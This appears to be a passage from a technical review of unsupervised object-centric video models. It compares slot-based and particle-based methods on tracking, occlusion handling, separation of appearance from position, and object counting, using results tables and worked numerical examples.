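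The breakdown of SCALOR's score suggests that explicit positions don't make a model worse at keeping track of objects, despite SCALOR's lower score in the VMDS column. For every 100 true objects, counted once per frame, SCALOR had 20.7 misses, 4.4 false positives and 0.8 identity switches, for a total of 25.9 errors and a MOTA of 74.1%. ViMON had 0.7 switches and OP3 had 0.2, so almost all of SCALOR's deficit comes from objects it missed, often because it had merged them with a neighbour. Of the objects that SCALOR mostly detected, it also mostly tracked 98%, about the same share as ViMON.

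MONet has the opposite problem. On VMDS, it detected 74.2% of objects for most of their time in the video but tracked only 35.7% for that long, with 19.7 identity switches per 100 true objects.

ViMON's two links through time, the predicted masks and the recurrent memory, prevent most of these switches. Removing one of them lowered its MOTA on VMDS from 86.8% to 70.6%, and removing the other lowered it to 81.4%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which link.

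### Same colours, occlusion and texture

The sprites in VMDS have random colours, so colour alone nearly identifies them. Weis and colleagues tested an untrained baseline that groups the pixels of each frame by colour, then joins groups in neighbouring frames if their masks overlap. It mostly tracked 93.3% of the objects, more than any model except OP3. However, its MOTA was slightly below zero because it produced about one false positive for every true object.

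The next table shows how the percentage of mostly tracked objects changes when the videos get harder. Part of each drop may come from the number of sprites, since every video in the two harder sets has at least two.

| Model | VMDS | Heavy occlusion | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViMON | 85.0 | 63.0 | 70.4 |
| OP3 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 66.3 |
| SCALOR | 66.7 | 46.8 | 46.2 |
| Tracking-by-Animation | 58.3 | 38.3 | 45.2 |

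OP3 handles occlusion best, but its performance drops the most when all the sprites have the same colour. Weis and colleagues found that it tends to put similarly coloured objects into one slot. This surprised them because two simple shapes should be easier to encode separately than one complicated shape. Their explanation is that the models represent only the visible part of each object. A partly covered object has a complicated visible outline, so the models learn to encode such outlines and can also encode two objects as one.

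Rotation was a problem for ViMON in particular. Its MOTA fell to −10.4% when sprites rotated, but a version trained on videos with rotation, size changes and colour changes reached 78.7%. The first version's ability to track objects did not extend to rotation, which was absent from its training videos.

On the textured videos, every model the researchers could test had a negative MOTA, meaning errors outnumbered true objects. ViMON scored −85.5%, SCALOR −99.2% and OP3 −110.4%. OP3 had 0.2 identity switches per 100 true objects, the same as on plain VMDS, but the share of objects it mostly tracked fell from 96.3% to 16.2%. An object has to be detected before it can switch slots, so a low switch rate is reassuring only when the model also detects most objects.

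### Training a slot to resemble itself

Pretrained image features, which VideoSAUR introduced to this line of work, made textured video more manageable. But VideoSAUR's training does not directly reward a slot for staying with one object. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, added such a reward in a model called SlotContrast. It reconstructs image features as VideoSAUR does, and has a second loss that compares the slots of neighbouring frames. For slot $i$, the version they implemented is

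$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i},s_t^{i})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i},s_t^{k})/\tau\right)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 0.1. The loss is small when slot $i$ is more similar to itself in the previous frame than any other slot is.

Suppose slot 1 holds the red ball, and its similarity to the red ball's slot in the next frame is 0.9 and to the blue ball's is 0.6. If the red ball stays in slot 1, the fraction is $e^9/(e^9+e^6)\approx0.95$ and the loss is 0.05. If the balls swap slots, the fraction is about 0.05 and the loss is 3.05.

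The sum includes slots from other videos in the same training batch. With 64 videos and 7 slots each, slot 1 has to match itself among 448 candidates. If the loss compared only the slots within one video, the model could reduce it by keeping each slot close to its starting value, whatever the video showed. But every video starts from the same learned set of initial slots, so the model has to store something specific to this video to distinguish its slot 1 from slot 1 in another video.

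Manasyan and colleagues tested both versions on MOVi-C, a set of synthetic videos with up to 11 textured everyday objects. Over whole videos, FG-ARI was 49.7 with reconstruction alone, 54.8 when the loss compared slots within each video and 69.3 when it compared slots across the batch.

Comparing whole-video scores with per-frame scores gives a rough idea of how much of this improvement concerns identity:

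| Model on MOVi-C | FG-ARI per frame | FG-ARI over the video |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 64.0 | 49.7 |
| VideoSAUR | 75.5 | 64.8 |
| SlotContrast | 75.1 | 69.3 |

SlotContrast and VideoSAUR separate the objects in single frames about equally well, but when the slots have to stay consistent for 24 frames, SlotContrast's performance drops about half as much as VideoSAUR's. SlotContrast's masks are less accurate, with an mBO of 32.7 against VideoSAUR's 38.9.

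Real video is much harder. On YouTube-VIS, SlotContrast scored 45.1 per frame and 38.0 over whole videos of up to 76 frames. A version of VideoSAUR with newer image features scored 40.5 and 31.2. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score already appears in single frames, which don't test whether a slot keeps the same object over time. Manasyan and colleagues gave SlotContrast's first-frame masks to SAM2, a tracker trained on about 190,900 labelled object tracks. This raised the whole-video score only to 46.3, although SAM2 was at a disadvantage because it could not pick up objects that appeared later.

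### Predicting the next slots, or copying them

SAVi and SlotContrast use a learned predictor between frames. In *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model worked better when they removed the predictor and copied the old slots, although one might expect the predictor to learn how objects move.

Their own model, RandSF.Q, has a predictor that is harder to replace with copying. It receives the image features of the next frame as well as the current slots. In training, both inputs come from randomly chosen recent frames. To prepare the slots for frame 7, the predictor might get slots from frame 4 and features from frame 6, along with a code for how old each one is. Copying the slots from frame 4 would leave them three frames out of date, so training pushes the predictor to learn how slots change. When the researchers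 trained with only the latest slots and features, the sum of FG-ARI and ARI (the same measure with background pixels included) fell from 108.0 to 81.6.

On a version of YouTube-VIS with more precise labels, RandSF.Q scored 58.0 on FG-ARI with SlotContrast's loss and 60.4 with VideoSAUR's, while SlotContrast scored 49.4. In April 2026 Zhao and colleagues added results for the 2022 edition of the dataset, where the advantage almost disappeared: RandSF.Q scored 51.8 and 51.6 with the two losses, and SlotContrast scored 51.4. RandSF.Q's masks were still better, with an mBO of 32.2 or 34.0 against 29.7. How much its predictor helps separate objects in real video therefore seems to depend on the test videos.

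Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, argue that keeping an object in the same slot requires matching slots between frames, not prediction. They first divided each frame of YouTube-VIS into slots independently. This nearly matched SlotContrast on single frames, with an ARI of 41.7 against 41.9, but scored only 12.1 against 32.1 over whole videos because the slot order changed from frame to frame. MONet had the same problem, but this test used real video and much better image features.

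They then replaced SlotContrast's predictor with a copy of the previous slots. The whole-video ARI was 33.0 with copying and 32.1 with the predictor, a difference within the variation between training runs. So at least in SlotContrast, the predictor's contribution to consistency was too small to measure.

Their own method keeps the independent division and reorders the slots afterwards. It computes the cosine distance between every old slot and every new one, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance. For two balls, the distances might be:

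| | New slot 1 | New slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old slot 1, red ball | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Old slot 2, blue ball | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Keeping the order gives a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and swapping gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The algorithm picks the lower total, so it swaps the new slots and the red ball returns to slot 1. On YouTube-VIS, this matching reached an ARI of 30.1, close to SlotContrast's 32.1, with no learned parameters for linking frames. But its results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 compared with 0.8 for SlotContrast.

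Li and colleagues also report that when slots are copied forward, the best pairing always matches each slot with itself. They take this as evidence that simple copying keeps assignments consistent, but it shows only that each slot resembles its own previous state more than it resembles the other slots. A slot that gradually shifts from one person to another could still pass this check at every step.

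### Slots from a single image

SemanticSlots is trained without any video. In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) observe that most slot decoders receive only the slots, so each slot has to store its object's location and becomes outdated when the object moves. Their decoder reconstructs a frame's image features patch by patch, using both the slots and the real features of the preceding patches. It can infer locations and outlines from those features, so the slots can mostly describe what each object looks like. The masks come from the decoder's attention, which shows how strongly each patch draws on each slot.

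The researchers trained this model only on still images. In one test on YouTube-VIS, they computed the slots from the first frame of each video and never updated them. These frozen slots could still divide up the later frames, with an mBO of 60.8 over whole videos. Updating the slots on every frame raised it only to 62.8. Over 36 frames, the frozen slots' mBO fell by 1.4% with the model's decoder, and by 19.5% and 14.7% with two decoders that could not use the new frame's features.

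Sabri and colleagues compared the version with updated slots to earlier models. Each cell gives FG-ARI and then mBO, both over whole videos. RandSF.Q is the variant with SlotContrast's loss.

| Dataset | SlotContrast | RandSF.Q | SemanticSlots |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS, precise labels | 48.8 / 34.5 | 58.9 / 39.4 | 77.5 / 62.8 |
| MOVi-C | 59.9 / 27.7 | 67.4 / 29.2 | 66.8 / 36.4 |
| MOVi-D | 63.9 / 26.7 | 77.5 / 27.4 | 76.4 / 35.5 |

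The improvement on real video is very large, and most of it seems to come from the decoder. VideoSAUR scored 59.8 mBO on YouTube-VIS when it was given the same decoder and trained on video. On the two synthetic sets, SemanticSlots has better masks than RandSF.Q but is no better at separating foreground objects, even though the earlier models were tested there with a smaller image network. SemanticSlots also tends to leave some slots unused, which keeps it from splitting the background into pieces. Sabri and colleagues give this as a reason for its high ARI, which reached 86.6 on YouTube-VIS, but this part of the improvement has nothing to do with following objects.

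### Tracking or repeated recognition

If a frozen slot keeps selecting the same dog, it does so because the dog still looks like the description from the first frame. This is repeated recognition rather than tracking in the usual sense, since the slot contains no record of where the dog was a moment ago or which way it was moving. In a video with one dog and one skateboard, both processes would give the same slots, so we cannot tell from high whole-video scores on such footage which one a model is using.

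Two identical objects can swap slots when they pass each other. Suppose two small red balls move towards each other, each by 0.2 per frame, at slightly different depths so that they pass without touching. In one frame, the ball in slot 1 is at −0.1 and the ball in slot 2 is at 0.1. In the next frame, the balls have traded places, so there is again one at −0.1 and one at 0.1.

A frozen slot has no information to distinguish between them. A model that copies its slots forward may have stored the positions, but then the best match for slot 1 is the ball now at −0.1, which is the wrong one. Only a model that has also stored the direction of travel would predict that the first ball is at −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. Random guessing would be right in half of the videos, so a fair test would compare the rate of swaps after such crossings with 50% and count merged balls separately.

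SlotContrast's loss does little to prevent a slot from swapping between identical objects that are close together. The loss treats the same slot number as the same object and penalizes changes in the slot's contents. Those contents change a lot when a red ball replaces a blue one, but hardly at all when it replaces an identical red ball in almost the same place.

The same-colour videos from Weis and colleagues come close to this test, but the sprites can still differ in shape, and the published scores for that set do not separate swaps from merges. Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that their newer model, SemanticSlots, can confuse identical objects because it prioritises recognition over continuity. In *Occam's Razor*, another newer paper, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced SlotContrast's loss by dividing each slot into one part for lasting appearance and another for changing state.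 They also expect their model to struggle with several identical objects.

This also matters for objects that are similar but not identical. Li and colleagues rely on pretrained features that they say already distinguish individual objects. Manasyan and colleagues found that the raw features from the same family of image networks mainly reflect categories, so two people or two dogs have similar features. Training a small extra network to adapt the features raised the whole-video FG-ARI from 33.7 to 38.0 on YouTube-VIS, but only from 68.4 to 69.3 on MOVi-C, where most objects in a video belong to different categories. This suggests that pretrained features are much better at distinguishing objects from different categories than objects from the same category.

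Some evidence from the older models counts against pure recognition. When sprites in VMDS gradually changed colour, no model's MOTA shifted by more than 2 points, although colours never changed in training. A slot that matched only the original colour would have lost its sprite, so the models must have updated their slots along the way and matched them to the object's recent state. This is a form of continuity, but it doesn't require the model to predict motion.

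A constant slot number is good evidence of identity, at least in simple scenes, if the model has found the object and the object stays visible and looks different from its neighbours. In real video, it is safer to assume only that the slot holds the region that best matches what it held before. If the slot held a dog, that region may be a different dog or two dogs at once. This interpretation also fails when the object disappears, because there is no matching region. Li and colleagues state that their method cannot restore an object's identity when it comes back into view. On 60 MOVi-C videos in which an object vanished completely and returned, SlotContrast's mBO for those objects was only 21%, compared with 16% for reconstruction alone.

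## Are appearance and position kept apart?

To recognise the blue ball when it comes out from behind the red one, a model must have preserved the ball's appearance while its position changed. SQAIR and the particle models have separate variables for appearance and position, while an ordinary slot stores both in one vector. In both designs, the numbers meant to describe appearance can also encode position.

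### How position gets into the appearance code

Some models infer an object's position first and then encode a crop of the frame at that position. Daniel and Tamar's earlier particle model for still images, from *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles* (2022), makes this order explicit:

$$q(z\mid x)=q(z_p\mid x)\,q(z_a\mid x,z_p).$$

The appearance code $z_a$ depends on the position $z_p$ because $z_p$ determines which part of the image the appearance encoder receives.

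Suppose the red ball's centre is at 0.3 but its position variable is 0.2, and the glimpse has a scale of 0.4. Within the glimpse, the ball's centre is at $(0.3-0.2)/0.4=0.25$, slightly right of the middle. If the decoder reproduces this off-centre picture and the spatial transformer pastes it at 0.2, the ball appears at $0.4\times0.25+0.2=0.3$, its true position. The reconstruction is perfect even though the position variable is wrong by 0.1, because the appearance code stores the ball's offset within the glimpse.

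A constant error of this kind does little harm. But if the glimpse lags behind a fast ball and catches up when the ball slows down, the appearance code changes although the ball looks the same. SQAIR can have this problem because it takes its first glimpse at a predicted location. Kosiorek and colleagues note that this glimpse shows the object in detail only if the prediction is right.

A moving camera has a similar effect. *SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a soccer ball lying on a bed while the camera moves around the room. The ball stays still, but its size and location in the image change. MONet's code for the ball changed with the viewpoint although the model was given the true object masks, so poor segmentation could not be the cause. This single example doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

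SIMONe gives each object one code for the whole video and each frame one code for things that affect the entire scene, such as the viewpoint. With 16 slots and 16 frames, it uses 32 codes instead of the 256 needed to describe every object separately in every frame. An object's code cannot change when the camera moves, because the model computes it from an average over all the frames. This separates objects from the camera, but it does not separate an object's appearance from its position. A ball's code contains its colour, its place in the room and, if it moves, its path.

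Newer slot models have another source of leakage, the pretrained image features they start from. These usually come from a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. Because attention ignores the order of the patches, designers add a positional encoding that indicates where each patch is. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this positional information reaches the output. For each of 100 microscope images, they trained linear probes to predict position from about 2.5% of the patches and tested them on the rest. The images showed materials with no natural top or bottom, so a probe could not find a patch's height by recognising sky or ground.

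The probes predicted position from DINOv2 features with an $R^2$ of 0.8 or more. Some channels increased steadily across the image regardless of its content. DINOv3, which encodes the relative positions of patches, had the same problem. A slot that averages such features over a ball's patches will contain information about the ball's location, even if its designers intended it to describe only appearance.

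### A loss that penalizes movement

SlotContrast's loss rewards a slot for resembling itself in the next frame. If the slot contains position, the loss in effect penalises movement. For example, suppose a slot has two numbers, one for colour and one for horizontal position. If a red ball jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, its slot changes from $(1,-0.5)$ to $(1,0.5)$, and the cosine similarity is only 0.6, compared with 1 for a slot that covers a motionless wall.

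In *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations for Video Dynamics Modeling*, Wei, Nejjar and Fink (2026) argue that this is why slots tend to settle on static background, while moving objects are split across several slots or switch between them. Their model, STAITUS, divides each slot into appearance and pose (position and scale). It applies the consistency loss only to appearance, so a ball can move without increasing that loss. A second mechanism keeps the slots spatially separate within each frame.

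Wei and colleagues report better masks and more stable tracking than earlier models on synthetic and real video. These results fit their explanation, but a model can track well even if its appearance part still contains position information. Paudel and colleagues argue that STAITUS's appearance part does contain it, because that part takes DINO features as input. Training a probe to predict position from the appearance part alone would test this.

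### Separating what lasts from what changes

*Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides each slot by how long the information should last. A local state describes the object in the current frame, and an identity state is meant to describe it throughout the video. The model, DSSA, reconstructs the frame's features from the local state, and a GRU uses the local state to update the identity state. SlotContrast's loss applies only to the identity state. A stop-gradient, which blocks the training signal, prevents this loss from changing how the model computes the local state.

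DSSA also weakens the update to a hidden object's slot, which standard slot attention applies at full strength. It multiplies each patch's weight by the square root of the slot's share of that patch. A slot with a share of 0.01 in every patch is then updated at 10% of full strength, and one with a share of 0.81 at 90%.

On YouTube-VIS, DSSA's whole-video FG-ARI was 70.1, compared with 60.4 for the better version of RandSF.Q. Tran and colleagues also selected 53 MOVi-C videos in which an object disappears completely and returns. On these videos, the ARI was 71.3 for DSSA, 69.1 for RandSF.Q and 47.4 for SlotContrast. These scores include every object and every frame, so they only partly reflect how each model handled the object that disappeared.

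There is less evidence that the two states contain different information. The local state varies over time only 1.33 times as much as the identity state, although it is meant to change with every frame. A small network trained to predict each object's bounding box reached an average IoU of 52.1% from the local state and 50.7% from the identity state. The identity state was somewhat worse for recognising an object's category, with an accuracy of 24.2% against 28.4%, even though the category does not change during a video. A network that forecast later frames did almost equally well with either state, with an ARI of 66.5 for the local state and 66.6 for the identity state.

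So the identity state still contains position. The design allows this because the GRU starts each update from a mixture of the old identity state and an estimate of where the object is now. But separating the training signals does seem to help. Without the stop-gradient, DSSA's whole-video ARI on MOVi-C fell from 68.6 to 56.9, and its FG-ARI from 67.6 to 60.2.

### Holding appearance while position changes

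In iSEE, Paudel and colleagues separated appearance from position in the inputs, the slots and the decoder. They started from SlotContrast and split each slot of 64 numbers into 60 for appearance and 4 for position. The appearance part uses features from a version of DINOv2 that has no positional encoding and that Pawlowsky and colleagues had retrained to reproduce the original features. The position part uses only the patch coordinates, which are the same in every frame.

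iSEE represents each coordinate $x$ by the pair $\sin(\pi x/2)$ and $\cos(\pi x/2)$, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates together take four numbers. The slot's attention averages these over the object's patches. For an object that covers one patch at the centre of the frame, the horizontal pair is $(0,1)$. For an object with patches at −0.5 and 0.5, the centre is the same but the average is $(0,0.71)$. The position part can therefore represent an object's width as well as its location.

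When slots compete for a patch, iSEE adds a score for matching appearance to a score for matching position. The decoder then computes the object's centre and size from the position part of the slot alone, and describes each patch by its coordinates relative to them. *Invariant Slot Attention* (Biza et al., 2023) introduced this use of a separate reference frame for each slot, and STAITUS uses it too. Ignoring a constant factor, a patch at 0.5 in a ball with centre 0.3 and size 0.2 has the relative coordinate $(0.5-0.3)/0.2=1$. If the ball's centre moves to 0.6, the patch at 0.8 has the same relative coordinate. The network that draws the ball receives only these coordinates and the appearance part of the slot, so it can draw the ball in a new place without changing its appearance.

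To detect whether an object is hidden, iSEE uses the slot's shares of the patches before the model rescales them to a full-strength update. It averages these shares over small blocks of patches near the object's last visible location and divides the highest average by the slot's previous maximum in the same video. If the ratio falls below 0.5, iSEE puts the slot on hold. The hold ends when a similar ratio, based on the slot's four largest shares anywhere in the frame, rises above 0.9.

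Suppose the previous maximum for the blue ball's slot is 0.8 on both measures. When the red ball covers the blue ball, the local value drops to 0.3, a ratio of 0.38, and the hold begins. When an edge of the blue ball reappears, the frame-wide value rises to 0.6, a ratio of 0.75, and the hold continues. Once that value reaches 0.76, the ratio is 0.95 and iSEE updates the slot again. Paudel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and use the test only after training the slot model.

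During a hold, the appearance part does not change, while a small network called the walker updates the position part. The walker starts at the object's last visible location and follows whatever is there from frame to frame by matching image features. If a cone covers a ball and carries it away, the walker follows the cone.

The training target for the walker is the position that iSEE assigns to the slot just after the object reappears, so no one has to label the hidden positions. This target is only correct if the right slot picks up the object again; otherwise the walker is trained on the path to a different object. Longer occlusions count for more in the loss. Paudel and colleagues also made extra training examples by treating some visible stretches of video as if the object were hidden.

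### Returning to the same slot

The main test uses LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which cones cover a target object and may carry it across the scene. With a static camera, iSEE returned the target to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, and SlotContrast did so after 32%. These rates mostly describe objects that move while hidden, because the researchers scored every suitable occlusion in which the target moved more than 10 pixels but only 50 of the 550 in which it moved less.

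The next table gives the percentage of occlusions after which the object returned to its own slot. RAM is a tracker trained with boxes, object identities and visibility labels.

| Videos and length of occlusion | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-CATER, static camera, up to 1 second | 63.4 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| LA-CATER, static camera, over 4.2 seconds | 23.9 | 77.5 | 88.7 |
| LA-CATER, moving camera, over 4.2 seconds | 13.7 | 64.2 | 69.5 |
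| KITTI driving videos, up to 2.2 seconds | 29.0 | 48.4 | 87.1 |

On rendered video, iSEE comes fairly close to a tracker trained on labels. On KITTI, it loses about half the cars, even though they are hidden only briefly. Paudel and colleagues found only 39 occlusions of cars in that dataset, so iSEE's advantage over SlotContrast there comes from fewer than ten cases. In some failures, the slot moved onto a similar-looking object while its own object was hidden.

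They also measured how often a predicted box overlapped the hidden object's true box, averaging over lenient IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. With the static camera, iSEE scored 80.9% and RAM 85.0%. While a cone was carrying the target, iSEE scored 78.7% and a control that left the box at the target's last visible position scored 41.9%, so iSEE did more than keep the box at that position. With a moving camera, iSEE's score for carried objects fell to 46.3%.

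The researchers obtained these boxes by fitting a linear map from slots to positions on visible frames of other videos. The scores therefore show that the hidden object's position can be decoded from the slots, although a person could also, without training anything, read the centre that iSEE's decoder computes.

### How much the separation contributes

Paudel and colleagues added iSEE's components one at a time and measured the results on LA-CATER with the static camera. Both columns are percentages.

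| Version | Returned to own slot | Position found while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2 | 6.6 |
| With the test for hidden objects | 77.6 | 19.6 |
| With the slot also split in two | 71.0 | 6.9 |
| With position-free features as well | 82.0 | 30.1 |
| With the walker as well | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Most of the improvement in identity comes from detecting that the object is hidden and leaving its slot unchanged, which works even when appearance and position share one vector. Splitting the slot into appearance and position parts made both scores worse at first, and they recovered only when the image features no longer included a positional encoding. Storing the two separately apparently helps little if the appearance part can still get position from its input.

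The ablation cannot show how much the split contributes, because it includes no model with position-free features and an undivided slot. The new features alone might account for some or all of the rise from 71.0% to 82.0%.

Probes measure leakage more directly. On MOVi-C, Paudel and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes to predict an object's position from different parts of the model. They first subtracted each object's average position, so a probe could not succeed just by using the object's identity to predict its usual position.

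| Input to the probe | Numbers | $R^2$ for position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DINOv2 features | 384 | 0.833 |
| Features without positional encoding | 384 | 0.552 |
| SlotContrast's whole slot | 64 | 0.597 |
| iSEE's appearance part | 60 | 0.525 |
| iSEE's position part | 4 | 0.727 |

In iSEE, the four position numbers predict where an object is better than the 60 appearance numbers do, but the appearance numbers still contain a lot of information about position. Paudel and colleagues attribute this to the appearance part's input, because those features predict position about as well even without positional encoding. Removing the encoding may leave other clues, such as the background around an object, which changes as the object moves. Separating the two parts still makes position easier to find and use.

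Another experiment tests Wei and colleagues' claim that a consistency loss on the whole slot conflicts with motion. When Paudel and colleagues applied SlotContrast's loss to all 64 numbers in each iSEE slot instead of only the 60 for appearance, the $R^2$ of the position part on LA-CATER fell from 0.937 to 0.693. Without the walker, the score for locating hidden objects also fell, from 30.1% to 13.0%. But the share of objects that returned to their own slots hardly changed (83.1% compared with 82.0%). So there is a conflict, but in this model it damaged the record of position with little effect on identity.

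### Changing one variable at a time

A researcher could test whether leaked information affects what the model draws by swapping the appearance codes of two objects and checking whether the objects stay in place.

A model could fail if its glimpses are off-centre. Suppose the red ball's position variable is 0.2 and its appearance code places it 0.1 to the right, at 0.3. The blue ball's position variable is −0.2 and its appearance code places it 0.1 to the left, at −0.3. After the appearance codes are swapped, the model draws a blue ball at 0.1 and a red ball at −0.1. The swap should change only the colour of the ball at each location, but it also shifts that ball by 0.2, or 5 pixels in a frame 50 pixels wide. Measuring this shift over many pairs would show how much the appearance codes affect where the model draws objects. The reverse test would change only the position variable and measure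 how far the object moves and whether its colour or shape changes.

Published edits of this kind are mostly shown as example images. Kabra and colleagues combined the object codes from one video with the frame codes from another, and the resulting images show the first video's objects from the second video's viewpoint and with its lighting. In *Compositional Video Synthesis by Temporal Object-Centric Learning*, Akan and Yemez (2025) removed objects by setting their slots to zero, and replaced or added objects using slots from other videos. They designed the slots to be independent of an object's pose, but their examples change whole slots, and such edits can look convincing even if each slot mixes appearance and position.

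iSEE's planning test is a measured intervention on position. Paudel and colleagues trained a network to predict the next slots from the current ones and an "action" for each slot. The action was the change in the slot's position part, compressed to two numbers. They then used gradient descent to find actions that would arrange the objects of a MOVi-C video into a star. Over 20 videos, the average distance between the objects' mask centres and their targets fell from 25.1 to 5.2 pixels, in frames 128 pixels wide.

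They also compared position changes with changes in a whole slot. SlotContrast has no position part, so they compressed the change in all 64 numbers to two in the same way. Over ten predicted frames, SlotContrast's FG-ARI was 9.4 points lower than when it encoded the real future frames, while iSEE's was 3.9 points lower. The position part therefore gives the predictor a more useful description of motion than an undivided slot does.

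The planning result is good evidence that the predictor and decoder use the position part, because changing it moved the drawn objects close to their targets. It is weaker evidence that the position values are calibrated, because if an action moves an object too far, gradient descent can choose a smaller action. The distance score also leaves out appearance, so an object could change colour or shape on the way to its target without affecting the score.

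## Can these models count?

To count the balls in a frame correctly, a model needs one slot for each ball and none for anything else. SQAIR came close to this with moving digits but not with pedestrians. Papers on later slot models mostly report mask and tracking scores instead of counting accuracy, and many of these models have no variable meant to give a count.

### Where the number comes from

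In SQAIR, the count is the sum of the presence variables. In the particle models DDLP and LPWM, the count depends on the transparency threshold a person chooses. If four particles have transparencies of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 gives two objects and 0.3 gives three.

SAVi and VideoSAUR have a fixed number of slots, so a model with seven slots has seven whether the frame contains one ball or five. A person can try to count the objects by assigning each patch to the slot with the largest share of it, then counting the slots that have at least one patch. But this count includes any slot whose only patch is a piece of carpet. It also includes the one or more slots that the background takes up, because no variable marks them as background.

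### A right count with the wrong objects

A model can get the count right without finding every ball. If a frame contains a red, a blue and a green ball, and the model misses the blue ball but uses two slots for the red one, three slots are still occupied. The table shows the results when we match predictions to balls, requiring an intersection over union above 0.5.

| What the model finds | Count | Misses | False positives | MOTA |
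|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ball once | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green, and red split 60/40 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Green, and red split 50/50 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.33 |

With an even split, neither half overlaps the red ball enough to match it, so the red ball counts as missed too.

Every prediction either matches a true object or is a false positive, and every true object either has a match or is a miss. Therefore

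$$\text{predicted count}-\text{true count}=\text{false positives}-\text{misses}.$$

Missed objects and false detections offset each other in a model's total count, while MOTA penalizes their sum. In the VMDS test by Weis and colleagues, SCALOR made about 25 of these errors per 100 true objects, but its total count was only about 16% too low.

Kosiorek and colleagues show a similar failure in SQAIR. When a 6 and an 8 overlapped, the model drew a 6 and a small 0, so it had the right number of digits but got one wrong. It corrected this in the next frame.

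Counting frame by frame can also hide errors in tracking objects over time. SQAIR sometimes rediscovered every digit in each frame instead of propagating the old ones. If it also drops the old slots, each frame's count is right, but two digits in a ten-frame video produce 20 separate objects. The model would then have perfect per-frame counting accuracy but give the wrong number of digits for the whole video. A counting score should therefore come with the numbers of misses, false positives and identity switches.

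### The prior, the noise and the cap

The scene alone does not determine the count. In AIR, adding an object improves the training objective if the better reconstruction outweighs the cost of describing the object. Let $E$ be the squared error that the object removes, $\sigma$ the assumed pixel noise, $D$ the divergence of its appearance and position variables, and $\rho$ the prior probability of adding another object. If we ignore uncertainty about the count itself, the condition is

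$$\frac{E}{2\sigma^2}>D-\log\rho.$$

A faint object of 100 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.1, has $E=1$. If $D=5$, $\sigma=0.3$ and $\rho=0.5$, the left side is 5.56 and the right side is 5.69, so it is better to leave the object out. Raising $\rho$ to 0.9 lowers the right side to 5.11, which makes it better to include the object. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 instead also makes inclusion better, because the left side rises to 50. A fully bright digit of the same size is worth including under all of these settings, so the values of $\sigma$ and $\rho$ matter mainly for faint or small objects.

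SQAIR learns its prior on the number of new objects, so this prior also reflects how many digits the training videos contain. The noise level is fixed at 0.3. When Kosiorek and colleagues let the model learn this level, it typically fell to a low value early in training, and the model then settled on zero objects and never learned.

In the example, lower noise favours adding an object, but early in training, when the model draws badly, it favours drawing nothing. Leaving out the bright digit gives a squared error of 100, while drawing an equally large blob in the wrong place gives 200. Compared with drawing nothing, the blob lowers the log-probability by 556 when the noise is 0.3 and by 5,000 when it is 0.1. Fixing the noise for the first 10,000 training steps and learning it afterwards solved the problem, but Kosiorek and colleagues decided that this was not worth the added complexity.

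Every model also has a cap on how many objects it can represent. SQAIR limits the number of objects at any one time, SCALOR allows one proposal per grid cell, and slot models cannot represent more objects separately than they have slots. Researchers often choose the cap using what they know about the data. For example, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, used 11 slots for MOVi-C, which has up to 10 objects per scene, and 24 for MOVi-E, which has up to 23. Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, set the cap for photographs to the largest number of labelled masks plus one for the background. In one collection this gave 20, after they set aside one image with 38 masks. Training uses no labels, but a cap chosen this way gives the model information about how many objects a scene may contain.

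### Three digits after training on two

SQAIR generated a video with three digits, although its training videos never had more than two. So the architecture does not limit the model to two digits. The drawing procedure can paste more glimpses, and the learned prior gave some probability to a third digit.

A three-digit video generated from SQAIR's prior does not show that SQAIR can count three digits in a real video, because generation does not use the inference network. AIR's drawing procedure also allowed three digits, yet Eslami and colleagues found that AIR almost always miscounted them after training on at most two. The third digit could even be considered a mistake, since a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would never generate it. A better test would be to give SQAIR real videos with three digits and score both the count and the matches.

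### When there are more slots than objects

Slot attention updates every slot at full strength, so surplus slots rarely stay empty. Using more slots also gives the decoder more numbers to reconstruct the frame from. The extra slots therefore tend to split an object, as in OP3, or divide up the background.

In an extreme case, the slots do not follow objects at all. Kipf and colleagues trained SAVi, SCALOR and SIMONe on synthetic videos with scanned everyday objects and photographic backgrounds. Without hints about the objects, the slots in all three models mostly settled on fixed regions of the image, often rectangles or stripes. Counting non-empty masks would then give about the same number for every video.

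Changing the number of slots can help, but no single number suits every scene. Ouyang and colleagues found that the number of slots greatly affected the mask quality of fixed-slot methods on varied photographs. A number tuned for a whole dataset will still be too high for an image with one object or too low for an image with twelve.

### Methods that adapt the number

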